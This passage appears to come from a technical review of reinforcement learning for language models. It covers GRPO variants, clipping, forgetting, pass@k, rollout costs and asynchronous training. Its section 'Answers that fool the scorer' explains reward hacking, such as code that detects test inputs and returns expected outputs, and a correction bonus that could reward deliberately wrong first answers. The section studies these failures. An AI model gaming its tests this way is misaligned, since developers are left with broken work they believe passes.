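Dividing by the standard deviation introduces a second bias. When one answer in 16 is correct, the division multiplies the update by about 4.1, and when half are correct, by 2. Questions that the model almost always fails or almost always solves therefore get extra weight. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) reviews an earlier result that GRPO with large groups maximises 2 arcsin √p instead of p, where p is the chance of solving a question. The slope of this function, 1/√(p(1 − p)), is the weight a question gets, which is about 10 at p = 0.01 and 2 at p = 0.5. Extra weight on hard questions may be desirable, but questions with p = 0.99 get the same weight as those with p = 0.01, even though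 the model has little left to learn from them.

Dr. GRPO, the corrected version in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, removes both divisions. Rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0 then give advantages of 0.75, −0.25, −0.25 and −0.25. In tests with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, wrong answers became much shorter, with little or no loss of accuracy. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated with later work, lists seven other methods without length normalisation. *DAPO* still divides by the standard deviation but gives every token in the group equal weight.

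These corrections bring GRPO close to a method Luo used for image captioning in 2020, which subtracts the average reward of the other answers from each answer's reward. Subtracting the group mean instead gives the same advantages, apart from a constant factor of G/(G − 1). With one update per batch and no KL penalty, Dr. GRPO is essentially the same algorithm applied to a much larger model.

### Rare tokens and the clip

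PPO's clip limits the relative change in a token's probability, which restricts rare tokens most. *DAPO* gives the example of two tokens with probabilities of 0.01 and 0.9. With a maximum ratio of 1.2, the first can rise only to 0.012, while the limit for the second is 1.08, which no probability can reach. The team found that training quickly made the model's answers to some questions nearly identical. They raised the upper limit from 1.2 to 1.28 but left the lower one at 0.8, because loosening it would let training push the probabilities of rare tokens to zero. With the higher limit, a token that moved exactly to the limit with each batch would rise from 0.01 to 0.5 in 16 batches instead of 22. Answers became more varied, and the AIME score rose by 2 points.

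*MiniMax-M1* (2025), a report from the AI company MiniMax, describes a different solution. Its method, CISPO, caps the ratio but keeps the token in the update. The push on each token is

min(rₜ, cap) × Aₜ × ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ)

where the program treats the capped ratio as a fixed number. With a ratio of 1.5, a cap of 1.2 and an advantage of +1, PPO gives no push and CISPO gives 1.2. This retains information from every token, but a token that has already become much more likely continues to rise until the next rollouts.

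*When Importance Sampling Misallocates Credit* (2025) criticises using the probability ratio to weight each token's update. Among tokens with a positive advantage, those that have already gained probability have a ratio above 1 and get more weight than those that have lost probability. Each update can therefore widen the gap between them. Capping the ratio limits this effect but does not reverse it.

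### Ratios for whole answers

The surrogate uses the old model's states, and this weakness becomes more serious as answers grow longer. *Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization* (Cai, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the exact correction for a token multiplies its own ratio by the ratios of all earlier tokens. PPO and GRPO leave out the earlier ratios. In GRPO training runs, the ratio for single tokens stayed fairly stable along the answer, while the product of the ratios drifted further and further from 1.

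Including the full product of the ratios is impractical because its variance grows so quickly with the number of tokens that a handful of answers would determine the whole update. If the logarithms of the ratios vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.05, the variance of the product is about 11 after 1,000 tokens and 7 × 10¹⁰ after 10,000, according to the formula that Cai and colleagues derive.

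Group sequence policy optimization (GSPO), which Zheng and colleagues proposed in 2025, uses the geometric mean of all the ratios in an answer:

s = (r₁ × r₂ × … × r_T)^(1/T)

GSPO clips this single number and applies it to every token. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that because the reward is given for the whole answer, the correction should also be made for the whole answer. Averaging smooths out changes in individual tokens, so GSPO needs a much narrower clipping range. Its limits are on the order of 0.0001 from 1, compared with 0.1 for GRPO.

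Clipping a whole answer can discard a lot of useful data. Suppose 990 tokens of a correct answer keep their old probabilities and ten become twice as likely. GRPO drops those ten tokens and trains on the rest. GSPO computes a ratio of about 1.007 for the whole answer, which is outside its range, and drops all 1,000 tokens. *Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences* (2026) reports that GSPO's updates are generally more stable than GRPO's, but that such tight limits can slow learning.

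GSPO's stability probably comes from its clipping. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with and without GSPO's ratio as a weight, keeping the clipping in both cases, and the learning curves mostly overlapped. The weight changes almost nothing because the clipping range is so narrow that any answer that passes has a ratio very close to 1. Like TRPO, GSPO therefore limits the shift in states without correcting for it.

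Cai and colleagues try to get closer to a correction by weighting each token by the geometric mean of the ratios up to that point, with a clipping range that narrows for later tokens. Their runs with GRPO and GSPO eventually collapsed as answers lengthened, while their method kept improving and scored up to 48% higher than GRPO in relative terms on mathematics. However, GRPO is a weak baseline. In the same tests, *DAPO*'s changes alone raised an 8-billion-parameter model's average score from 27.7% to 34.6%. The new method also uses a mean instead of the product of the ratios, so its weights remain far from the exact ones.

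### What developers report using

DeepSeek used GRPO with a reference model to train its general-purpose chat model (*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, 2024). MiniMax kept CISPO for its next generation of models (*The MiniMax-M2 Series*, 2026), capping the ratio from above and setting the lower limit at zero, so tokens that the current model has become very unlikely to choose can lose almost all their weight. *ACLArena* (2026), which trains agents on a succession of tasks, uses GSPO throughout because GRPO's token ratios are expected to become unstable over long rollouts.

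Few direct comparisons between these methods exist at scale. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) chose CISPO because of a 2025 comparison by Khatri and colleagues, in which CISPO reached the highest eventual performance of the past year's algorithms. Published recipes can also be incomplete. The *DAPO* team's first GRPO run scored 17 points below DeepSeek's result on the same base model, and the team suspected that DeepSeek's report had left out critical training details.

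## What on-policy reinforcement learning improves in language models, and what it leaves unrepaired

Reinforcement learning often improves a language model more than further supervised fine-tuning does. Training on the model's own prefixes is one possible reason, but reinforcement learning also changes the objective and uses bad answers as well as good ones. Researchers separate these factors by changing one at a time, or by comparing how a model handles its own mistakes with how it handles another model's.

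### New rules and new surroundings

In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an 11-billion-parameter Llama model that can read images, then continued with either more fine-tuning or PPO, using equal compute. One task was to combine the numbers on four playing cards to make 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. The other task was to follow directions through a city. The model trained with compass directions and then had to use commands such as "left" and "slightly right". The prompt always stated the current rule.

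Chu and colleagues also changed the visual input, training the model on black cards and New York streets and testing it on red cards and other cities. Scores are percentages, calculated over single steps for navigation with new commands.

| Test | Before | More fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards as text, new values | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Cards as images, new values | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
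| Navigation from text, new commands | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation from images, new commands | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |
| Cards as images, new colour | 23.6 | 13.7 | 41.2 |
| Navigation from images, new cities | 16.7 | 11.1 | 77.8 |

A score of 1.3% is far worse than guessing among a handful of commands, so the fine-tuned model probably kept giving compass directions. This serious failure has little to do with exposure bias, because the prompt was unfamiliar, not the model's own output.

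In the same experiments, a checker commented on each answer during reinforcement learning, and the model could try again with its failed attempts still in the prefix. Reinforcement learning improved the score on new card values by 0.48 points with one round of checking and by 5.99 points with ten rounds and the same compute. The model may have learned from seeing its own mistakes, though extra rounds also give it more chances to find an answer.

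### Correcting its own mistakes

In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues directly tested whether training on one set of mistakes prepares a model for another. Their models answered each problem twice. Before the second attempt, they were told that the first might contain an error, but not whether it did. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash solved 52.6% of a set of competition maths problems at the first attempt but 41.4% at the second, because it often replaced right answers with wrong ones.

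The researchers first tried supervised fine-tuning on pairs made of a wrong answer from the original model and a correct one. As training went on, the model got better at correcting the original model's first attempts, even on new problems, but worse at correcting its own. The two tests differed only in which model wrote the first attempt, so this is good evidence of exposure bias.

A programming experiment with Gemini 1.0 Pro showed a similar gap. Fine-tuning on correction pairs raised the share of another model's faulty programs that it could repair from 47.3% to 59.8%, but when the fine-tuned model revised its own programs, its success rate fell from 56.1% to 54.3%. SCoRe, the researchers' reinforcement-learning method, repaired only slightly more of the other model's programs, 60.6%, but revising its own raised its success rate from 52.4% to 64.6%. The two tests used different problems,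 which makes the comparison less exact.

Training a model on its own attempts was still not enough to teach it to correct its mistakes. When Kumar and colleagues used ordinary reinforcement learning to reward the second attempt, both attempts improved, but the second did not improve more than the first. The model had learned to give its best answer first and then repeat it, which earns as much reward on the training problems as learning to correct mistakes.

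SCoRe discourages this in two stages. In the first, it rewards good second attempts while a strong KL penalty keeps the first attempts close to the original model's, so there are still mistakes to correct. In the second, it rewards both attempts and adds a bonus to the reward for the second:

bonus = α × (second attempt's reward − first attempt's reward)

Correcting a wrong answer adds α to the reward, making a right answer wrong subtracts α, and repeating an answer adds nothing. The table gives the percentage of 500 maths problems solved.

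| Training | First attempt | Second attempt | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 41.4 | −11.2 |
| Fine-tuning on correction pairs | 52.4 | 54.2 | +1.8 |
| Reinforcement learning on single attempts | 61.8 | 59.4 | −2.4 |
| SCoRe without its first stage | 59.2 | 61.4 | +2.2 |
| SCoRe without the bonus | 60.0 | 62.6 | +2.6 |
| SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | +4.4 |

SCoRe raised second-attempt accuracy by 23 points over the original model. Most of that gain, 14.4 points, came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones. Another 7.4 points came from better first attempts, and only 1.2 from correcting more wrong answers. The trained model corrected about one in seven of its wrong first answers.

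### Keeping old skills

Fine-tuning a model on a new task can damage its other abilities, and reinforcement learning usually does less damage. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) trained models on one task at a time and measured the average change on the others. For fine-tuning, they used correct answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The results below, for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, show the change on the trained task and then the average change on the other tasks, in percentage points.

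| Trained task | Supervised fine-tuning | REINFORCE | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | +25.2 / −27.8 | +17.8 / −7.7 | +18.4 / −3.4 |
| General knowledge | +11.1 / −38.5 | +8.6 / +0.1 | +14.6 / +0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | +25.5 / −36.4 | +7.5 / +0.8 | +60.4 / +0.5 |

Besides on-policy data, GRPO's KL penalty or its comparison of answers within a group might explain why models trained with it forget little. Removing the penalty made little difference in most cases. Models trained with plain REINFORCE, which doesn't compare answers, also forgot little, though they learned less on most of the tasks.

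Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, tested whether forgetting depends on using on-policy data or on learning from wrong answers. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on science questions with four methods. GRPO and a simple form of REINFORCE used the model's own answers, while supervised fine-tuning and SimPO used fixed answers from other sources. Only GRPO and SimPO also made wrong answers less likely. The model forgot much less with the two on-policy methods, and learning from wrong answers made little difference.

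The answers also have to come from a recent version of the model. Chen and colleagues found that fine-tuning models on correct answers they had written before training began still caused severe forgetting. Forgetting almost disappeared when the researchers collected new answers from the model at the start of each pass through the data. Developers may therefore get most of the reduction in forgetting without generating new text for every update.

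Shenfeld and colleagues explain the benefit in terms of how far training has to move the model. Suppose a model solves an equation by algebra 30% of the time and by drawing a graph 10% of the time, and otherwise gets it wrong. Keeping only its correct answers leaves 75% algebra and 25% graphs. Of all distributions that contain only correct answers, this is the closest to the original, with a KL divergence of ln(1/0.4), or 0.92. If the fine-tuning data contain only graphs, the divergence is ln(1/0.1), or 2.30. If the data contain only a method that the model would choose once in a million attempts, it is 13.8.

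The KL divergence between the original and trained models on the new task explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-classification task and 71% in language models. Chen and colleagues found that this relationship did not always hold in their experiments.

On the small task, Shenfeld and colleagues also found that a model doesn't have to generate its own training data to avoid forgetting. They calculated which correct labels were closest to the original model's predictions, and supervised training on these labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning on the outputs of a model trained by reinforcement learning worked about as well as reinforcement learning itself. On-policy training therefore preserves old skills mainly because its targets are close to what the model already does. This is an advantage over ordinary fine-tuning, but it is separate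 from learning to recover from mistakes.

### Checking an answer and writing one

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proposes that reinforcement learning succeeds because judging answers may take fewer examples to learn than writing them. Similarly, a person can tell whether a route through a maze reaches the exit without knowing the right turn at every junction. Once training has found a simple judge, reinforcement learning only has to consider policies that would do well under a simple judge, a much smaller set than all possible policies.

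Swamy and colleagues tested this on summarisation using direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. In the offline version, the pairs came from a fixed collection of human comparisons. In the online version, they trained a reward model on the same comparisons, had the current model write 25 summaries per prompt, and used the summaries the reward model scored highest and lowest as a new pair. The rest of the training was the same.

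In comparisons judged by GPT-4o, the online version won by about 10 to 12 percentage points across different amounts of data. This is puzzling because the reward model was trained only on the same human comparisons, so its scores could not add any information. Swamy and colleagues prove that the two versions should reach the same result if training is perfect and the reward model and policy can represent exactly the same preferences.

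If easier checking explains the gain, the gain should vanish when checking is as hard as writing. They created this situation in two ways:

- They asked for two-word summaries, which are almost as easy to write as to judge. Online training then improved the win rate over the offline model by only about 1 point.
- They scored ordinary summaries by ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a reference summary. A judge then needs to know the reference, and a model that knew it could simply copy it. Online training brought no improvement.

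Both predictions came true, but exposure bias could also explain the first result. A two-word summary has almost no prefix in which to make a mistake, so training on the model's own prefixes should hardly matter. The second test is better because the summaries were of normal length. But a reward model without access to the reference can only estimate the ROUGE-L score, and a poor reward can hide the benefit of better prefixes.

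Swamy and colleagues doubt that recovery from mistakes explains the gains, since a language model cannot delete a bad token once it has written it. This objection is fair when the task is a short summary, but weaker when the model can write a correction or a second attempt, as Kumar and colleagues' models did. Swamy and colleagues' argument about information also depends on the reward model having learned from a fixed set of comparisons. With an answer key or a test suite, every new answer can be checked, so each rollout can add information that the original data did not contain.

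### Answers the model never writes

Reinforcement learning cannot reward an answer that the model doesn't produce. When Chu and colleagues skipped the initial fine-tuning, the model rambled and ignored the required format, and every run of reinforcement learning failed. When they fine-tuned a model too much on one card rule, it kept applying that rule, and reinforcement learning could not restore its ability to use the other.

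Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, asked whether reinforcement learning lets a model solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve. They used pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p at each attempt, its chance of success in k attempts is

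1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model can therefore improve at one attempt and get worse at many. The probabilities below are invented.

| Model | Easy problem, one attempt | Hard problem, one attempt | Average, one attempt | Average, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 30% | 2% | 16% | 99.7% |
| After reinforcement learning | 90% | 0.1% | 45% | 61% |

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one or a few attempts, but the original models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On one maths benchmark, an original model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. In one of their own training runs, single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts gradually fell.

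Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result in mathematics. The researchers read the reasoning behind the original model's correct answers to the hardest problems it had solved. On a school-level test, the model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 problems. In programming, passing every test by luck is very unlikely.

Yue and colleagues also found that the original model gave high probability to the trained model's reasoning, so it could already have written similar solutions. That test used only two problems, while the pass@k results are stronger evidence because they cover several model families and kinds of task.

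By contrast, a model trained on a stronger model's reasoning beat its original version however many attempts each was allowed. Using another model's text was an advantage for learning new approaches, because it contained some that the trained model would rarely or never have tried alone.

These experiments show what particular training runs achieved in open models available in early 2025, so they do not set a limit for reinforcement learning in general. Programs trained by reinforcement learning have discovered new strategies in games such as Go. Yue and colleagues leave open whether much more training would let a model overtake its original version, and suggest better exploration and multi-turn interaction with an environment. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues the opposing view that reinforcement learning can go beyond the original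 model when it follows a curriculum, a planned order of training problems.

The order of problems could matter because training on easier ones first can make correct answers to harder ones more frequent. A model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts at a problem will produce a correct answer in fewer than one in 1,000 groups of eight attempts. If easier problems first raise its success rate to 2%, about 15% of groups will contain a correct answer. The limit then depends on the skills the model learns during training as well as what it could do at the start.

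### Fewer ways to be right

Reinforcement learning tends to make a model's answers more alike, even when several different answers are correct. The earlier example of algebra and graphs shows how this can happen. The ideal result would keep the two methods in their original ratio of three to one, but ordinary gradient updates do not. If the program adjusts a separate score for each method, the average push on a score is

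π × (reward − average reward)

where π is the method's current probability. Correct answers earn 1, so the average reward is 0.4. The push is 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 for algebra and 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 for graphs. Both methods become more likely, but algebra gains faster and the ratio between them widens. Random sampling can widen it further, because the model may use no graphs at all in a small group of answers.

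This loss of variety explains part of what Yue and colleagues observed. They raised the trained model's sampling temperature until its output had the same entropy as the original model's. The trained model then solved slightly more problems when given many attempts at each, but still fewer than the original. A higher temperature makes all unlikely tokens more common, including wrong ones, so it cannot restore a particular method that training has made rare.

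Other adjustments didn't solve the problem either. Generating 32 answers per problem during training instead of 8 helped slightly. A small KL penalty, which should have kept the model closer to its original behaviour, left single-attempt accuracy about the same but greatly lowered the share of problems solved within 128 attempts. Six algorithms, including PPO and GRPO, gave similar results.

Someone who asks a question once benefits from a model that reliably chooses a good method, but a developer who runs hundreds of attempts and checks them automatically may do better with a model that tries more varied methods.

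### One score for a long task

A successful run can contain a mistake and its correction. If the only reward comes at the end, REINFORCE and GRPO make both more likely. Over many runs, the mistake should become less likely, because runs that contain it succeed less often. If runs with a certain mistake succeed 40% of the time and equally common runs without it succeed 80% of the time, the mistake's average advantage is −0.2.

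Smaller effects are much harder to learn. In an 80-turn run, one choice may change an agent's chance of success by only one percentage point. When about half of all runs succeed, it takes roughly 10,000 runs, split equally between the two options, just to reduce the standard error of the comparison to the size of the effect. Hard tasks provide even less information, because GRPO gets no training signal from a group in which every run fails.

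Li and colleagues found that GRPO hardly changed how their smaller software agent failed. After training, the agent submitted a solution for 53.4% of tasks, up from 52.1%, and about half of the runs without a submission still used up their budget. Unlike supervised fine-tuning, GRPO did not teach the agent to finish. The small training set makes this a weak test of reinforcement learning on long tasks, but the result shows how little an agent may learn from a few hundred tasks when success is rare.

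The same study provides only indirect evidence about recovery. It compares complete runs, so a better score could mean that an agent made fewer mistakes or that it corrected more of them. Kumar and colleagues' test of first and second attempts distinguishes these two explanations, but it covers only one correction of a short answer.

### Answers that fool the scorer

Reward hacking is behaviour that earns a high score without doing what the developer wanted. For example, a model might write a program that passes its tests by recognising the test inputs and returning the expected outputs. Supervised fine-tuning would teach this trick only if it appeared in the examples, but reinforcement learning can produce it without any, because the model generates many answers and training reinforces whichever ones score well.

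The danger is greatest on problems the model rarely solves honestly. Suppose it tries a trick once in 1,000 attempts, and the trick always passes. Tricks make up 0.2% of passing answers on a problem the model solves honestly half the time, but 99% on a problem it solves honestly once in 100,000 attempts. Training on the second problem therefore teaches the model almost nothing except the trick, which it may then use on easier problems too.

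A reward based only on the final answer can also reinforce bad reasoning. Yue and colleagues checked the hardest problems that a trained model had answered correctly. The model had at least one valid solution for 23 of 25 problems in a school-level test and for 4 of 6 in a competition test. For the rest, it had reached the right answer through wrong reasoning, which a check of the answer alone would have accepted. The original models had similar rates, so reinforcement learning had not caused the problem here.

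Reward models can also misjudge answers unlike those in their training data, and Swamy and colleagues note a persistent concern that policies learn to exploit such errors.

Even a reward designed to encourage correction can create the wrong incentive. In SCoRe, two right answers together earn 2, while a wrong answer followed by a right one earns 1 + α. Kumar and colleagues recommend setting α above 1, so the second sequence earns more. If credit for the bonus reaches the first attempt, a model could increase its reward by answering wrongly first and then correcting the answer. There was no sign of this in mathematics, where first-attempt accuracy rose from 52.6% to 60.0%.

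## What it costs to generate training data from the model itself

Reinforcement learning and on-policy distillation need new text from the model throughout training, because every update changes what the model would write. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) can use a fixed set of examples. Even when a teacher model writes them, it does so only once, and developers can reuse them for every pass and every student.

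Training on existing text is also fast, because a transformer processes a known 10,000-token answer in one pass but needs 10,000 successive passes to generate an answer of that length.

### An estimate for one question

Suppose a model has 8 billion parameters of 2 bytes each. It runs on a processor that reads 3.35 trillion bytes per second from memory and performs 400 trillion useful operations per second, which is realistic for Nvidia's H100. Generating a token takes about 2 operations per parameter. Training on a token takes about 6, because training also requires computing the gradient.

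| | SFT on one 10,000-token answer | Reinforcement learning on 16 such answers |
|---|---|---|
| Operations for writing | none | 2.6 × 10¹⁵ |
| Operations for training | 0.5 × 10¹⁵ | 7.7 × 10¹⁵ |
| Time for writing | none | 48 seconds |
| Time for training | 1.2 seconds | 19 seconds |

Reinforcement learning needs 21 times as many operations but takes 56 times as long. Generating the answers takes 48 seconds, although the arithmetic alone would take only about 6. For every new token, the processor has to read all 16 billion bytes of the model from memory, which takes 4.8 milliseconds whether it extends one answer or all 16. *SortedRL* (2026) also identifies memory bandwidth as the main limit on generation speed.

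The estimate leaves out the stored intermediate results for each answer, which the processor must also read at every step. Answering several questions at once reduces the reading per question, because the processor reads the model once per step for all of them, but with enough questions the stored results fill the memory.

### Waiting for the longest answer

Generation takes up most of the time in many training runs. *RollPacker* (2025) reports that it took about 70% of each training step on three tasks, compared with 21 to 23% for the update and 5 to 13% for scoring. The share rises with the length of the answers. In *History Rhymes* (2025), it was 91% for a maths model and 84% for a programming model with a limit of 16,000 tokens, and more than 95% when the limit was 32,000 or higher. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao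 and colleagues, 2026) reports only 49% on a workload with shorter answers.

Part of this time is spent waiting, because in ordinary synchronous training the update can't begin until the last answer in the batch is complete. In one batch that *EfficientRollout* (2026) timed, 99% of the answers were ready after 30 seconds, but the whole batch took 88, so the last 1% accounted for about two-thirds of the generation time. *History Rhymes* found that the first processor to finish its answers was then idle for about 76% of the generation phase.

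Better scheduling recovers some of the lost time. *TAILROLL* (2026) moves unfinished answers between processors and stops some answers early. With a 14-billion-parameter model and a limit of 16,000 tokens, this shortened the average training step from 52 minutes to 41.

Speculative decoding speeds up generation. A faster method drafts several tokens, and the model checks them all in one pass. If the check preserves the model's probabilities, the rollouts remain on-policy. *SRT* (2026) takes its drafts from the model's earlier answers to the same question, which often resemble the new ones.

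### Writing and training at the same time

Asynchronous training removes the wait by having some processors generate outputs continuously while others update the model. *AReaL* (Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system. Gholipour and colleagues cite a 2.77-fold gain in throughput for it, with final performance unchanged or improved.

The drawback is that some rollouts come from an older version of the model. The number of updates since that version is called the policy lag. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) points out that lag builds up while the model writes an answer and while the finished answer waits for the trainer. Long answers therefore tend to have the most lag.

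Older training data can look worse than it is because it tends to come from harder problems, which take longer to solve. In *DORA* (2026), answers from the current model were correct 58.9% of the time, compared with 55.6% for answers from one version earlier, which were also 47% longer. Among problems of similar difficulty, the accuracy gap disappeared. One update therefore hardly changed the quality of the answers, but training on older answers may still be less effective.

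Asynchronous training brings back a mild form of exposure bias because the model trains on prefixes that an older version of it generated. Importance weights, the probability ratios that TRPO and PPO use, correct for the choice of each token but not for the prefix before it.

### Two programs with the same weights

Rollouts can be off-policy even without lag. Developers usually generate text with one program, built for speed, and compute gradients with another. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the two programs assign different probabilities to the same token because they use different numerical precision and add numbers in different orders.

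The order of addition matters because computers round each result. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. The problem is worse in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks. A tiny difference can change which subnetworks a token goes through.

*Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) compared ordinary systems with one in which the two programs agreed exactly, and found that the mismatch alone could destabilise training in a wide range of set-ups. With carefully configured corrections, ordinary systems performed almost as well as the exact one.

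The best correction depends on where the mismatch comes from. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model on Countdown, a game of combining numbers to reach a target. In one condition, the generator used the current weights at 8-bit precision. In another, it kept the original weights for all 40 updates. Accuracy was 8.2% before training and 46.5% after training with on-policy data. The table gives accuracy after training.

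| Correction | Generator with 8-bit weights | Generator with old weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4% | 0.2% |
| Importance weights, capped at 2 | 43.2% | 20.9% |
| Score centering | 46.5% | 12.2% |
| Both | 46.0% | 32.0% |

In REINFORCE, a baseline leaves the average update unchanged only if the model draws its own tokens. When another program draws them, adding a constant to every reward moves the model towards or away from that program's choices. Score centering subtracts this average effect at each prefix. Score centering was enough for the 8-bit generator, whose error stayed at about 2% per token. When the generator used old weights, the error grew with every update, and the resulting bias made the next update worse.

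Other fixes make the two programs agree more closely. Li, Zhou and Lan list batch-invariant kernels, low-level routines whose result for one answer doesn't depend on which others are processed with it. For mixture-of-experts models, the generator can record which subnetworks it used so that the trainer can use the same ones. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) recommends FP16, a 16-bit number format that rounds more finely than the commonly used BF16. The paper argues that although importance weights can correct the gradient, they still leave the model tuned for the training program rather than the one that generates answers for users.

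*Beyond Precision* (2026) disagrees that the mismatch is a fixed numerical error. In its experiments, the mismatch grew as training became unstable, but was kept under control by lowering the learning rate when answers suddenly got longer. Li, Zhou and Lan's runs may have been too short to show this growth.

### How old the rollouts can be

How much lag is safe depends on how far each update moves the model. In *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, using GRPO with no special correction for lag. They varied the learning rate and the number of updates between sending new weights to the generator. The table shows the number of updates before the reward collapsed, which was the same for both models.

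| Learning rate | New weights every 8 updates | Every 16 | Every 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁷ | Stable | 160 | 160 |
| 10⁻⁷ | Stable | Stable | 320 |

Every run collapsed if the learning rate times the interval was 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ or more. Halving the learning rate therefore roughly doubled the longest interval that avoided collapse. If a run was still unstable at a lower learning rate, it only collapsed later, so a short run could look stable.

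The exact limit doesn't carry over to other set-ups. Pan (2026), in *Probe the Harness*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on school-level maths with a product 40 times as high, and uncorrected GRPO still scored 74 to 78% after 100 updates. With new model weights every 96 updates instead of 64, uncorrected GRPO peaked at 73 to 74% and then fell to between 10 and 28%. Adding importance weights capped at 2 prevented the fall, and those runs ended at 76 to 79%.

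Pan also describes two programming errors that can easily spoil such experiments. One training program computed PPO's probability ratios from the trainer's current weights instead of the generator's old ones, so every ratio was 1 and the clip had no effect, however old the data were. In another program, a queue reused the first batch for 33 updates, and every run with importance weights collapsed. With a new batch for each update, the same method reached 67 to 68%. Some published rankings of methods for training on old data may result from similar errors.

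Larger models show a similar pattern. *GAC* (2026) tested an 8-billion-parameter model at a lag of 16, and existing methods for training on old data scored 4 to 5 points below on-policy training. The paper's own method, which limits how far successive updates reinforce one another, scored 53.7%, compared with 53.8% for on-policy training.

The longest runs suggest that a small lag is manageable. *FlashREINFORCE* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 6,000 updates at a lag of about 4, and a 30-billion-parameter model for 1,450 updates at a lag of about 8. Its method drops a whole answer if the probabilities of the answer's tokens have changed too much, on average, since the model wrote it. When only individual tokens were dropped, training collapsed near update 1,200, and with no such filter, accuracy stopped improving after about 4,000 updates. Experiments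 with 40 or 100 updates would have been too short to reveal either problem.

Li, Zhou and Lan propose a measure that developers can check during training. Let r be the importance weight of a token. The effective sample size, as a share of the data, is

1 / average(r²)

If 90% of tokens have an importance weight of 0.5 and 10% have a weight of 5.5, the average weight is 1, but the effective share of tokens is only 31% because a few tokens dominate the update. On a 1.7-billion-parameter model, importance weighting began to fail at update 11, when the effective share fell below one half. Li, Zhou and Lan suggest sending new model weights to the generator at that point.

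### What one rollout teaches

A right-or-wrong score carries at most one bit of information, and it carries that much only when the model succeeds half the time. If the model succeeds once in a hundred attempts, each score carries 0.08 bits on average. In the example above, the scores for all 160,000 generated tokens carry at most 16 bits in total.

A teacher that grades every token of a 10,000-token answer provides 10,000 numbers. Many of them carry little information, since the teacher and student agree on most tokens, but the others help locate the mistakes. This is one reason Thinking Machines Lab needed so few updates to copy a model trained with reinforcement learning. A teacher can also grade an unfinished answer, whereas scoring the final answer requires the whole text.

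A teacher model can grade text much faster than it can write it. On the processor in the example, a 32-billion-parameter teacher could grade 10,000 tokens in about 1.6 seconds. Writing 5,000 tokens, as it might when taking over from a student, would take it at least 95 seconds. A human expert reading 250 words a minute would need about half an hour just to read the 10,000-token answer.

Developers who have only a score can still get more from each rollout. Some methods predict which questions are too easy or too hard and skip them. Gholipour and colleagues list one, GRESO, that needed 3.35 times fewer rollouts and halved the training time. Hu and colleagues used one answer to each of 128 questions instead of four answers to each of 32, and compared scores across the batch. Accuracy stayed within 0.5 points of the four-answer version.

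### Cheaper substitutes

Partial rollouts save the work already done on long answers. *APRIL* (2025) starts more answers than it needs, begins the update once enough are complete, and lets the model finish the others later. It reports an average throughput gain of 22.5% and slightly higher accuracy. An older version of the model generated the beginning of each resumed answer, so the answer is only partly on-policy. Each batch may also contain too many short answers, because these finish first.

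Another option is to use each rollout more than once. One replay method in the same survey mixes new answers with some that are up to 10 updates old. It raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 4.35 points without generating any more text. But too much reuse lowers accuracy, as it did for GRPO, *DAPO* and GSPO in *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026) when the number of updates per batch rose from 4 to 16. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026), however, reports faster training on very old rollouts with no loss in final performance, provided the method deals with the instability they cause.

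Corrupting correct prefixes avoids generation altogether, but the invented errors may not resemble the model's own. In Qiu and colleagues' retrieval experiment, they still produced about half of the gain, which is a good result for almost no extra computation. The benefit may be smaller in tasks where realistic errors are harder to invent.

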